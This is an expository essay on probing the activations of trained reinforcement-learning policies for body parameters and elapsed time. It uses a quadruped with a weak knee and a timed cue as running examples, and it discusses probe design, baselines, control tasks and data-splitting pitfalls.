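# Probing trained policies for what they represent about the agent's body and elapsed time

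## What a policy can hold about its body, the time and its task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes and remembers to its actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between observation and action. These activations may carry information that the network was not trained to output, such as how heavy the robot is or how long ago a signal came.

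Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small models trained to predict one chosen variable from the frozen policy's activations. How informative a successful probe is depends very much on the variable. A robot's knee angle is already in the observation, so finding it in the activations is unsurprising. The strength of the knee's motor is not in the observation, so a network can infer it only from how the leg has been moving.

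### From observations to actions

Training usually runs in episodes, each a stretch of interaction that ends with a reset. Within an episode the agent should maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Many training methods learn a value estimate alongside the policy, which predicts the agent's return from its current situation. These methods use the value estimate to evaluate actions during training, but a deployed robot needs only the policy.

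Anyone who probes an agent has to distinguish the policy from the value estimate, because the two often share a network. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) used a visual network to process images and pass its output to a controller of 128 units, which fed both the policy and the value estimate. A variable found in such a controller may serve only the value estimate.

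A feedforward network computes its action from only the current input. A recurrent network also carries some activations over from one step to the next, and this recurrent state serves as its memory. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) define the context length K as the number of steps that an agent can process at once. K is 1 for both plain feedforward and recurrent networks, but a recurrent network's state lets much older events affect its action. A transformer attends to a window of past steps, and its K is the length of that window.

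### A weak motor and a three-second wait

Suppose a four-legged robot has a weak motor in one knee. A lamp flashes once, and three seconds later the robot must start to walk. To do this well, it has to time the wait correctly and compensate for the knee from the first stride.

The motor half of this example has a real counterpart in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026), which describes a policy trained for a 68 kg quadruped whose joints can lose power. The policy receives the tilt and rotation of the trunk, the joint angles, the positions of the feet, the previous action, the commanded speed and some information about the terrain. It does not receive joint velocities, motor torques, foot contacts or the list of working joints. The separate network that estimates value does receive all of these in simulation, so a probe on that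 network would find the fault simply because the fault is one of its inputs.

The policy has to infer the fault from a history of recent readings. One of its inputs is the gap between each joint's actual and commanded angles. A weak motor tends to widen that gap, but a healthy motor under a heavy load may lag as well. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) gives a fault detector a window of observations because a single measurement does not always identify a failed actuator reliably.

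A variable can be in the network's input, in its memory, or in the world outside the network. The table sorts the usual candidate variables by where the robot's policy could get them.

| Variable | In the example | Where the policy can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Current posture | Angle of the weak knee now | Input, from joint sensors |
| Body parameter | Strength of the knee motor | Memory of how commands turned into movement; input, if the designer supplies an estimate |
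| Contacts and external forces | Whether a foot bears weight; a shove from the side | Input, if the robot has the right sensors; otherwise memory |
| Episode clock | Steps since the reset | Memory; the outside world, if something there changes steadily |
| Time since an event | Steps since the flash | Memory; the outside world, if the flash sets off a slow movement |
| Time remaining | Steps until the episode ends | Input, if there is a countdown; otherwise memory, given a fixed limit |
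| Phase of a repeating movement | Position within the stride | Input, from posture or a supplied phase signal |
| Goal | Commanded speed and direction | Input; memory, if the command comes only once |
| Stage of the task | Before the flash, waiting, or walking | Memory; the outside world, if finished work stays visible |
| Location | Place in the room | Input, if places look different; otherwise memory |
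| Plan | The next few footfalls | The policy's own computation |

### Body variables

Posture is the easy case, at least for robots with proprioception (sensors for the configuration of their own body), but what these sensors measure differs from robot to robot. The quadruped policy of Gravina and colleagues receives no joint velocities, while the robot in Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), *RMA*, measures them. Finding that joint velocity is decodable would therefore mean a little more in the first robot.

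A body parameter is a property that stays fixed within an episode, such as limb length, mass or motor strength. (If a motor fails partway through, both which motor failed and when it failed matter.) Kumar and colleagues explain that a robot can get information about its body from the difference between the movement it commands and the movement that results, because this difference depends on factors such as payload, motor strength and friction. Their robot estimates these factors jointly from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second of walking. In training, an encoder compresses 17 numbers that describe the body and the ground into 8, and a module on the robot learns to recover those 8. They point out that some parameters can vary together with identical effects on what the robot observes, and that the estimate only needs to lead to the right action. A probe for mass may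 therefore do poorly on a policy that handles heavy loads very well, because the policy represents a mix of mass and other parameters.

How much the history can reveal also depends on what the robot does. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, rewarded simulated robots for moving in ways that expose their own body parameters to an estimator. Estimates of total mass were accurate to within about 0.25 kg, for robots that could weigh up to 100 kg. The error for rotor inertia was about 0.005 kg m², which is large for a range of 0 to 0.015. The motors' maximum torque and speed were the hardest to estimate, because the robots had learned to stand and make small and medium movements, and a standing robot never reaches those limits. In the running example, a robot that stands still waiting for the flash may give its policy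 little evidence about the weak knee until it starts to walk.

Designers can also give a policy a body parameter as an input, so that it doesn't have to infer the parameter and hold it in memory. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), a recurrent network estimates how a payload has changed the torso's inertia and passes the estimate to the walking policy. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) similarly trains estimators for body velocity, foot height and foot contact alongside the policy, which receives their estimates. Probing such a policy for payload or contact would mostly confirm that it received the input. Probing is more informative for variables that no input gives directly. For example, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) probed a policy's recurrent state for the size of the cube.

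### Time variables

The episode clock counts from the reset, and time since an event counts from a cue or a contact. If the cue always came at step 100, the two would differ by a constant, so a probe can distinguish them only if the cue's timing varies across episodes. Time remaining is the limit minus the episode clock, so a policy that faces the same limit in every episode can compute one from the other. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) shows how to separate supplied time from remembered time in negotiating language models. In one condition, the agents learn the total time budget at the start and must track the time left themselves. In the other, they are told the number of seconds left at every turn.

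Phase is the position within a repeating movement and doesn't indicate how many repetitions have passed. Gravina and colleagues give their policy the phase directly, as a sine and a cosine for each leg. The policy also sets the stepping frequency ν, and the phase φ advances by 2πνΔt at each time step of length Δt, so the same phase change can take more or less time depending on the frequency the policy chooses. When the phase isn't supplied, it can often be inferred from posture. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) reports that a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, passes through similar postures in a fixed order. The researchers found this order in the sequence of the body's states, so the phase could be determined without looking inside the policy.

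Elapsed time can be measured in steps or in seconds. A step is one pass through the control loop, so at a control rate of f steps per second, n steps last n/f seconds. The three-second wait takes 150 steps on the 50 Hz controller of Gravina and colleagues. On the robot of Kumar and colleagues, it would take 300 steps of the walking policy, which runs at 100 Hz, and 30 updates of the module that estimates the body, which runs at 10 Hz. No common clock synchronizes the two. Deverett and colleagues set their agents intervals of 10 to 100 frames, or 167 to 1,667 milliseconds at 60 frames per second.

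A network without a clock input can track time by counting its own updates, and perhaps by following a regular physical process such as the swing of a leg. Either measure must still be converted to seconds. *Bayesian sense of time in biological and artificial brains* (Fountas and Zakharov, 2022) describes a model of human time judgements that accumulates salient changes in the activity of an image classifier as it processes a video, then uses a separate regression to convert the total to seconds. A probe trained on labels in seconds performs the same conversion, so its output is in seconds whether the network tracks seconds, steps or something else that grew at the same rate. As long as the control rate never changes, it is impossible to tell from the labels which of these the network tracks.

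### Task variables, and what the world can remember

The observation usually includes the goal, like the commanded speed above, but often not the stage of the task. The lamp is dark both before and after the flash, so the policy needs memory to distinguish the time before the flash from the wait after it. A plan, unlike everything else in the table, concerns actions the agent has not yet taken. No sensor measures it, so a policy that has a plan must compute it.

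Memory of location can be held inside or outside the network, and location offers the clearest case of memory outside it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. A folded page corner is an artifact, since someone must have seen the page unfolded first. They prove that at least one observation can be dropped from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about the next observation. In their experiments, agents searched a 13 × 13 grid for a goal, with or without a visible path to it. A simple learner with 16 weights per action collected more reward with the shortest path in view than one with 64 weights per action did without it.

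Agents can do the same with time. Deverett and colleagues found that a feedforward agent, with no recurrent state, learned to reproduce time intervals by moving its gaze along a fixed route, so its gaze position indicated how much time had passed. The robot in the example could start leaning slowly at the flash and set off once it had leaned far enough. A probe could then decode elapsed time from the policy's activations at every step, but only because the joint angles already encoded it.

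### When good behaviour needs the variable

Cherepanov and colleagues offer a measure of how much memory a decision calls for. If an event runs from step t_e to step t_e + Δt and the agent must act on it at step t_r, the correlation horizon is

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1.

A task in which every ξ equals 1 needs no memory, because the current observation is enough. With a one-step flash and a 150-step wait, ξ is 151, and the agent needs a window that long, a recurrent state, or a trick like the slow lean. Cherepanov and colleagues warn against inferring memory from success because an agent using such a trick may appear to remember.

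A time limit can make the best action depend on time even when nothing else in the task does. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a two-state game. The agent starts in A, where staying gives no reward. Jumping to B gives a reward of 1, but the agent then cannot leave and receives −1 at every further step until the episode ends. A jump with k steps left, counting the jump itself, therefore gives a total reward of 2 − k, so it is best to jump on the last step. A deterministic policy without memory or a clock cannot distinguish one step in A from another, so it must jump immediately or never. For any limit above two steps, never jumping is better. In a more complex example, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars can wait safely or risk overtaking. Pardo and colleagues show that an agent with the remaining time in its input adjusts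 its risk to the time and distance left, which an agent without that input cannot do.

If the time limit exists only for convenience in training and the task has no end, the remaining time should not affect behaviour. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in 200-step episodes, using a method that treats the cut-off as an interruption rather than an ending. The hopper went on to hop for at least a million steps.

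Estimating value can require information about time even when choosing actions hardly does. Balancing a pole takes much the same corrections early and late in an episode, but the remaining return shrinks as the end approaches. Pardo and colleagues found that the value estimate in this task declined accurately when the agent received the remaining time and settled on a constant when it did not. If the policy and value estimate share a network, as in the work of Deverett and colleagues, a decodable clock might arise because the value estimate has to track this decline.

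Body parameters are seldom strictly necessary either. Bohlinger and Peters note that engineers commonly train a policy on many randomised bodies without any information about which one it has, and get a controller that works on all of them, though conservatively. Such a policy may use the same cautious gait on a weak knee as on a sound one, and represent nothing about the knee.

### Decodable, used, part of a world model

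Three claims about the weak knee are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakness is decodable if a probe can predict it from the policy's activations in episodes the probe did not train on. Decodability shows only that the activations contain information about the weakness.

The policy uses the variable if its actions depend on what the activations carry about it. We can test this with an intervention, by changing the activations to indicate a sound knee. If the policy uses that information, the robot should stop favouring the leg. A variable can be decodable from the activations even if the policy doesn't use it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a simple example, a network that encodes the variable in one part of its activations and computes its output entirely from the other part.

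*World Models* (2026), a survey, defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how the agent's situation changes under its possible actions. The variable belongs to a world model if it forms part of such a model. Li and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a network contains a world model if a simple function can read the current state of the world from its activations. They leave the effects of actions to later work. On the survey's definition, a policy that holds the strength of the knee has at most one ingredient of a world model. It would also need to use this strength to predict the result of a possible action, for example that the robot will stumble if it pushes hard with that leg.

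## Fitting a probe and the comparisons it has to beat

To show that a variable is decodable, a researcher needs activations labelled with the variable's true value, a probe that predicts that value from the activations, and something to compare the probe's score with. The comparison causes the most trouble. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score alone is not enough to tell, because it depends on the probe and the data as well as the network.

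### Collecting the data

The researcher first freezes the policy's weights, then runs the policy for many episodes and records the activations and the variable's true value at each step. In simulation the true values are easy to record, because the simulator stores the strength of the knee motor and the time of the flash whether or not the policy receives them. The researcher then assigns each whole episode to a training, validation or test set. The researcher fits the probe on the training set, uses the validation set for choices such as which layer to read, and scores the probe on the test set.

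Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, followed this pattern with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. The agent's network updates its recurrent state three times per move, and they recorded the state after the third update. Fixing such details in advance helps keep labels aligned with activations. If a foot touches the ground for only a few steps, labels that lag the activations by one step will be wrong for a good share of the contact.

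Some studies split their data into only two sets. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) probes π0.5, a robot policy that receives camera images, joint readings and a written instruction, for the fraction of the task's time remaining. The procedure holds out a fifth of the trajectories, keeps the version of the probe with the lowest error on them, and returns that version's score on the same trajectories. This makes the score optimistic, though probably only slightly for a linear probe. A third set would remove the bias.

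### The probe

For a variable on a continuous scale, such as mass or elapsed time, a common choice is ridge regression. Let z_i be the vector of activations at step i and y_i the true value. The probe predicts

ŷ_i = w·z_i + b,

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ. If the rows of a matrix Z hold the activations, and Z and y both have mean zero, the solution is

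w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy.

The penalty matters because the activations of many units are correlated. Without it, the fit can give two such units large weights of opposite sign, which cancel on the training episodes but not on new ones. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and the number of steps, so it makes sense to standardise each unit and choose λ on the validation set. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) uses λ = 1 for probes fitted to up to 300,000 states. With that much data and activations of ordinary scale, a penalty that small changes the fit very little.

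For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a foot bears weight, the usual probe is logistic regression. It outputs a probability,

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z_i + b))),

and training minimises

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y_i is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For more than two classes, the probe has a weight vector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The smallest probes of Bush and colleagues read 32 numbers for one square of the board and choose among five classes, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A probe of that size can hardly memorise a training set of about 107,000 steps.

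A probe for an angle or phase should predict its sine and cosine separately, because 359° and 1° are almost the same posture but very different numbers. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) do this for the angle of a swinging pole.

### The score

For continuous variables the standard score is

R² = 1 − Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean of the true values in the test set. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always predicts ȳ gets 0. On new episodes a probe can do worse than that and score below zero. The mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|, is the average size of a miss in the variable's own units.

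Both R² and the error in the variable's own units are worth reporting, because R² depends on how widely the variable ranges in the test set. A probe that is off by 2 kg on every robot's mass gets an R² of 0.99 if the masses are spread evenly from 10 to 100 kg, but about −4 if they are spread evenly from 40 to 43 kg.

Plain accuracy is misleading when a probe predicts classes and one class is rare. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model that must decide at each moment of a conversation whether to speak, and speaking was right in only about 13% of their examples. A probe that always answers "stay silent" would be correct about 87% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average, over classes, of the share of each class that the probe gets right. For this probe it is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. Motor faults and foot slips are also rare. Bush and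 colleagues had the same problem because their agent never steps on most squares. They used macro F1, which scores each class by combining how often the probe is right when it predicts that class with the share of true cases it finds, then averages the scores over classes.

### Which activations, and how flexible a probe

How easily a probe can read a variable may depend on the layer. Bush and colleagues found little difference between the three layers of their agent, while Bhardwaj and colleagues found the remaining time easiest to read in early layers. Early layers are close to the input, so a high score there may only mean that the variable is easy to read from the input itself. A researcher who probes every layer and reports the best one should choose the best layer for the baselines in the same way.

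In a recurrent network, the result can also depend on which vector is probed. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type, carries a cell state c and a hidden state h from step to step. The cell state stores information, and the hidden state is h = o ⊙ tanh(c), where each entry of the gate o lies between 0 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. Only h goes on to the rest of the network. If a unit's gate is nearly closed, the unit can store the time of the flash in c while leaving almost no trace of it in h. Probing c therefore tests what the network has stored, while probing h tests what later layers receive at that step. Bush and colleagues probed the cell state.

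The probes above are linear, so they miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. Linear probes then did poorly, while nonlinear probes (small neural networks with two hidden layers) still reached an R² of 1. A low linear score is therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent.

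A flexible probe has the opposite fault, because it may compute the variable itself. Suppose the recurrent state stores only the last few commands and joint angles. A large enough probe could learn to compute the motor's strength from them, even though the policy never did. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes this concern and adds that larger probes need more data. Most people who probe a policy want to know whether the network has put the variable into a form that later layers can easily use, and a simple probe is better for that. Belinkov describes an opposing view, that the most complex probe is the right one because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That is correct if the question is about information, but activations cannot contain more information about the motor than the inputs that produced them, so the raw inputs would always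 do at least as well on this measure.

One can fit both a linear and a nonlinear probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared a linear probe with a one-hidden-layer network on models of symbol sequences. The linear probe scored 0.961 and the network 0.969 in one case, and they scored 0.560 and 0.525 in another. When the scores are this close, the choice of probe is unlikely to have produced the result.

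### A constructed example: scoring well without remembering the cue

In a constructed example, a lamp flashes once per episode, at a time C drawn uniformly between 1 and 4 s after the reset. A probe has to predict the time since the flash, y = t − C, where t is the time on the episode clock. Its score covers all steps with t between 4 and 10 s.

A variable distributed uniformly over a range of width L has variance L²/12. The clock covers 6 s, so its variance is 3 s². The flash time covers 3 s, so its variance is 0.75 s². The two are independent, so the target's variance is their sum, 3.75 s².

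Now take a policy whose activations carry the episode clock and nothing about the flash. The best available guess subtracts the average flash time, ŷ = t − 2.5. The error of this guess is C − 2.5, which has variance 0.75, so

R² = 1 − 0.75/3.75 = 0.80.

The error is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 s, so the mean absolute error is 0.75 s. The probe looks successful, but it would do just as well on a policy that couldn't observe the lamp. The table compares this clock baseline with probes that have some information about the flash.

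| What the prediction rests on | R² | Mean absolute error | Clock's squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; always 4.5 s | 0 | 1.63 s | None; the error is five times as large |
| Episode clock only | 0.80 | 0.75 s | 0% |
| Clock, and a flash time off by up to 1 s | 0.91 | 0.50 s | 56% |
| Clock, and a flash time off by up to 0.5 s | 0.98 | 0.25 s | 89% |
| Clock and exact flash time | 1 | 0 s | 100% |

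The last column is the useful one because it gives the fraction of the clock's squared error that the probe removes, (R² − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80). The clock alone reaches an R² of 0.80, so only a higher R² is evidence for a memory of the flash. A probe with an R² of 0.82 removes a tenth of the clock's squared error, and one with an R² of 0.95 removes three quarters.

Scoring the probe at a single clock time, say 7 s, also takes the clock out of the comparison. All the remaining variation in the target then comes from the flash time, so the clock alone gets an R² of 0. The probe that scored 0.95 overall would score 0.75 here if its errors are the same size at all times. Predicting the flash time C instead of the time since the flash has the same effect.

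The design of the task determines how well the clock predicts the time since the flash. If scoring covers W seconds and the flash varies over O seconds, the clock's R² is W²/(W² + O²), which is 0.50 when W and O are equal and 1 when the flash always comes at the same moment. The baseline should also allow a nonlinear fit. If scoring had begun at the flash, the average time since the flash would grow by half a second per second until 4 s and by a full second per second afterwards, so a straight-line fit would understate how well the clock predicts it.

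### The current observation and the untrained network

A probe can score well without relying on the policy's memory if the clock or the current observation is enough to predict the target. To measure how much the current observation can predict, the researcher trains an equally flexible probe on the raw observation instead of the activations. In the running example, this baseline would identify the robot that times its wait by leaning. For text, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an equivalent baseline, a classifier given only counts of short character sequences from the prompt.

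Bush and colleagues compared their probe on the agent's activations with a baseline probe on the raw Sokoban board. Widening the input from one square to a 3 × 3 patch improved the baseline significantly but barely improved the probe on activations. Each square's activations evidently already contained the relevant information about its surroundings. Both probes were linear, however, and a linear probe can't compute much from a raw board. Belinkov describes a harder comparison, a dedicated model trained to predict the variable directly from the input. If such a model receives only the current observation and still matches the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of memory.

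In a related test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained agents on camera images of the cart and pole and probed them for velocity. With three frames as input, the probe's error was about 10 or 11% of the error with shuffled labels. With a single frame, it rose to about 130%. A single frame does not show how fast the pole is moving, so the agents with three frames must have combined them.

A third comparison uses the same network with random weights. Random layers still pass on much of their input, and a random recurrent network can hold a fading trace of past events. It can also contain time cells, which are units whose activity peaks at a particular moment of an interval. For a fair comparison, the untrained network should receive observations recorded while the trained policy controlled the robot. If the untrained network controlled the robot itself, the movements would be erratic and the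 two probes would learn from quite different data.

Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* that the hardest baseline to beat depends on the variable. Their network navigates a small grid world and, when tested, receives only the initial layout, an instruction and its own past actions. They probed it for the current layout and compared the results with those from probing an untrained copy and from assuming that nothing had changed since the start. Location scores are accuracies, and the others are mean average precision, which weights rare and common object types equally.

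| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Untrained network | Initial layout, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own location | 99.5 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| Object types on the whole board | 64.4 | 24.4 | 82.2 |
| Object types next to the agent | 75.2 | 47.8 | 39.8 |

The evidence for location is very strong. For the whole board, predicting that nothing changes beats both the trained and untrained networks, because most objects never move. The trained network does much better than the untrained one, so a study with only the untrained baseline would have missed that this simple rule beats them both.

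### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The baselines so far change the probe's input. Another kind keeps the activations and changes the labels. The simplest version shuffles the labels across all steps, which destroys any link between the activations and the variable. If the probe still scores above chance on the test set, the procedure has an error, such as test data in the training set.

For continuous variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) turns this into a score, the probe error reduction:

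PER = 1 − (error on the true labels) / (error on the shuffled labels).

A probe trained on shuffled labels is easy to beat. In the cue example, it can do no better than always guessing 4.5 s, which gives a mean absolute error of 1.63 s. Predicting from the clock alone therefore gives a PER of 1 − 0.75/1.63 = 0.54, without any memory of the flash.

This kind of shuffling also doesn't measure whether a probe is too flexible. If every step gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new steps, however large it is. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They solved the problem with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets one random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. The probe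 can then score well on new sentences, but only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task, but it was far better at memorising and reached 92.8% on the control task, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

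Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. An untrained network scored 96.3% with a selectivity of 20.6, so by accuracy alone the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and on the untrained network rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode from those representations.

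*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to get labels from a language model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that all success on a control task comes from the probe, since the network may itself supply what the task needs. The objection is sound, so a high control score may reflect a property of the network, such as word identity being easy to read from it.

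Belinkov raises a more practical difficulty, that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply elsewhere. A robot has no vocabulary, but the same clock times recur in each episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds controls around a similar variable, position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes use a language model's hidden states at successive positions to predict whether patching a given state into the model will succeed. Patching states from early positions succeeds more often, so position alone is informative. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves only what position can predict. The real probes beat this second control by an average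 of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every success above every failure scores 1.

To fit its control probes, *Refit the Probe* keeps each sequence of labels intact but pairs it with a different sequence of activations. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, about the same as guessing from position alone (0.2423). Probes fitted to the original pairings reached 1.000.

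In the cue example, this control gives each episode the flash time of another episode. If the activations encode the clock, the control probe reaches an R² of 0.80. A real probe with an R² of 0.95 then beats a probe fitted to labels shuffled across all steps by 0.95, but beats the one fitted to swapped flash times by only 0.15. The second margin is the relevant one for memory of the flash.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This inference is too strong for agents, because what high selectivity shows depends on which regularities the control preserved. Selectivity also doesn't show whether the policy uses the variable. Testing that requires an intervention.

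### Errors peculiar to agents

A robot running at 50 Hz hardly changes in the 20 ms between steps. If a researcher assigns single steps at random, 80% to training and 20% to test, about 96% of the test steps have a direct neighbour, and so a near-duplicate, in the training set. Anything that stays fixed within an episode, such as a scuff on the floor in view of the camera, can also identify that episode. In the cue example, a probe could learn the flash time that goes with each of these identifying features, combine it with the clock, and reach an R² near 1 on a policy with no memory of the flash. Even a linear probe can do this if the network has more units than there are episodes and the features are distinct enough.

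Splitting by whole episodes prevents this leak, as long as the test episodes do not repeat the training levels or starting conditions. A control probe trained on swapped flash times can check the split. If the split leaks, the probe learns the swapped time for each tag and scores above 0.80. Shuffling the labels step by step would not reveal the leak.

Neighbouring steps also make a test set look larger than it is. Twenty test episodes at 50 Hz yield 6,000 scored steps in the cue example, but only 20 flash times. The clock's mean squared error, 0.75 on average, then has a standard error of about 0.15, so its R² will often fall between 0.77 and 0.83. A probe's R² of 0.83 is meaningful only if the probe also beats the clock on the same 20 episodes. Error bars should come from resampling whole episodes.

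A probe can mislead even when the data are split perfectly, because a well-trained policy does much the same thing every time, so time, place and posture advance together in every episode, including the held-out ones. The linear probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues reached an R² of 0.95 for remaining time and did far better with true labels than with shuffled ones. But when they changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same, the probe's output hardly changed, although progress on the new task should have dropped to zero. The probe had probably been tracking how far the scene had advanced, regardless of the instruction. They acknowledge that their label, normalised time in successful demonstrations, conflates elapsed time with task completion. A probe trained at a deeper layer, with swapped-instruction examples added, did respond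 to the swap, but its R² on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33. They attribute the drop partly to crude labels for the swapped examples and partly to the layer.

More varied behaviour helps to separate these variables. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probed agents for the hidden state of small artificial environments. On the agents' own play, the probes fell short in 106 environments. On uniformly random play, they still fell short in 102 of these and also in ten others, where the agents' uneven visits to the states had inflated the earlier scores. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so a coverage check alone would have missed the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider likewise collected their test data with random actions, in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

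Random actions suit a pole on a cart better than a 68 kg quadruped, which would fall over. They also give a recurrent policy a history unlike any it normally has, which may change its activations. For a walking robot, it is safer to keep the policy in control and vary the starting posture, the pushes the robot receives, and how long it waits in the same stance.

Body parameters provide few independent labels, because every step and every episode with the same robot has the same label. Suppose a policy has 128 recurrent units and the data come from 40 simulated bodies. If each body leaves a distinct average pattern in the activations, a linear probe can fit any masses to the 40 patterns, even random ones. On new episodes with the same bodies, the probe will seem to read mass when it is only recognising each body. Hewitt and Liang's control task can check for this, with bodies in place of words.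 The researcher gives each body a random mass, and if the probe still scores well, the test has measured recognition of bodies.

The remedy is to hold out all the data from each test body and to use enough test bodies. Even when two parameters are independent, their correlation in a sample of n bodies varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). This is 0.5 for five bodies and 0.1 for 101. With only five, the heavier robots may easily happen to have longer legs, and a probe that reads leg length will then appear to read mass.

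## Reading elapsed time from agents trained to time intervals

If an agent is rewarded only for waiting the right length of time, and it reliably earns the reward, something it has access to must change as time passes. This could be its recurrent state, its posture or gaze, or something else in view. A probe will usually find elapsed time in such an agent, so the useful questions are where the timing information is, what form it takes, and whether training produced it.

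### A counter that runs up and back down

Deverett and colleagues borrowed their task from experiments on humans and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen, and each action moves its gaze a little. Once it fixates on a central cross, a target labelled Go appears. A red cue (Ready) flashes, and after a sample interval a yellow cue (Set) flashes. The agent must then let the same interval pass before its gaze reaches the Go target, and it gets a reward if the two intervals match within a tolerance. The sample interval changes at random from trial to trial, so the agent can't rely on one memorised wait. An episode contains up to 50 trials, so knowing the time since the episode began is little help.

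The agent with a recurrent controller, an LSTM, reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including some it had not been trained on. To find out how, the researchers applied principal component analysis to the LSTM's cell state. The first principal component is the direction along which the units' combined activity varies most. Activity along it rose steadily from the Ready signal to the Set signal, then fell back to its starting value over the same length of time. Longer sample intervals gave higher peaks.

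Principal component analysis uses no labels, so it does not favour time over any other variable. The largest source of variation was still a counter, which is fairly convincing evidence that the network contains one. However, the researchers plotted averages over all trials with the same interval, so the plots do not show whether the agent waited longer on trials when the counter peaked higher.

How well a linear probe does on this component depends heavily on the label. Suppose the component rises by 1 per frame until Set and then falls by 1 per frame. After Set, its value is the number of frames left to wait, so a probe for time remaining gets an R² of 1. A probe for time since Set gets only about 0.26 across the ten sample intervals, because a value of 30 can mean that 20 frames of a 50-frame wait have passed, or 70 frames of a 100-frame wait. A probe for time since Ready, over whole trials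 with one fixed interval, gets 0, because the component takes each value once on the way up and once on the way down. Other directions in the 128 units may contain the missing information, but someone who probed only this component for time since Ready would conclude that the agent did not track time.

Between Ready and Set, the recurrent agent kept its gaze close to the centre, so the image contained little information about how much time had passed. After Set, the agent moved its gaze steadily towards the target, so one could predict elapsed time quite well from gaze position alone. The counter's rise before Set is therefore better evidence of memory than its fall afterwards.

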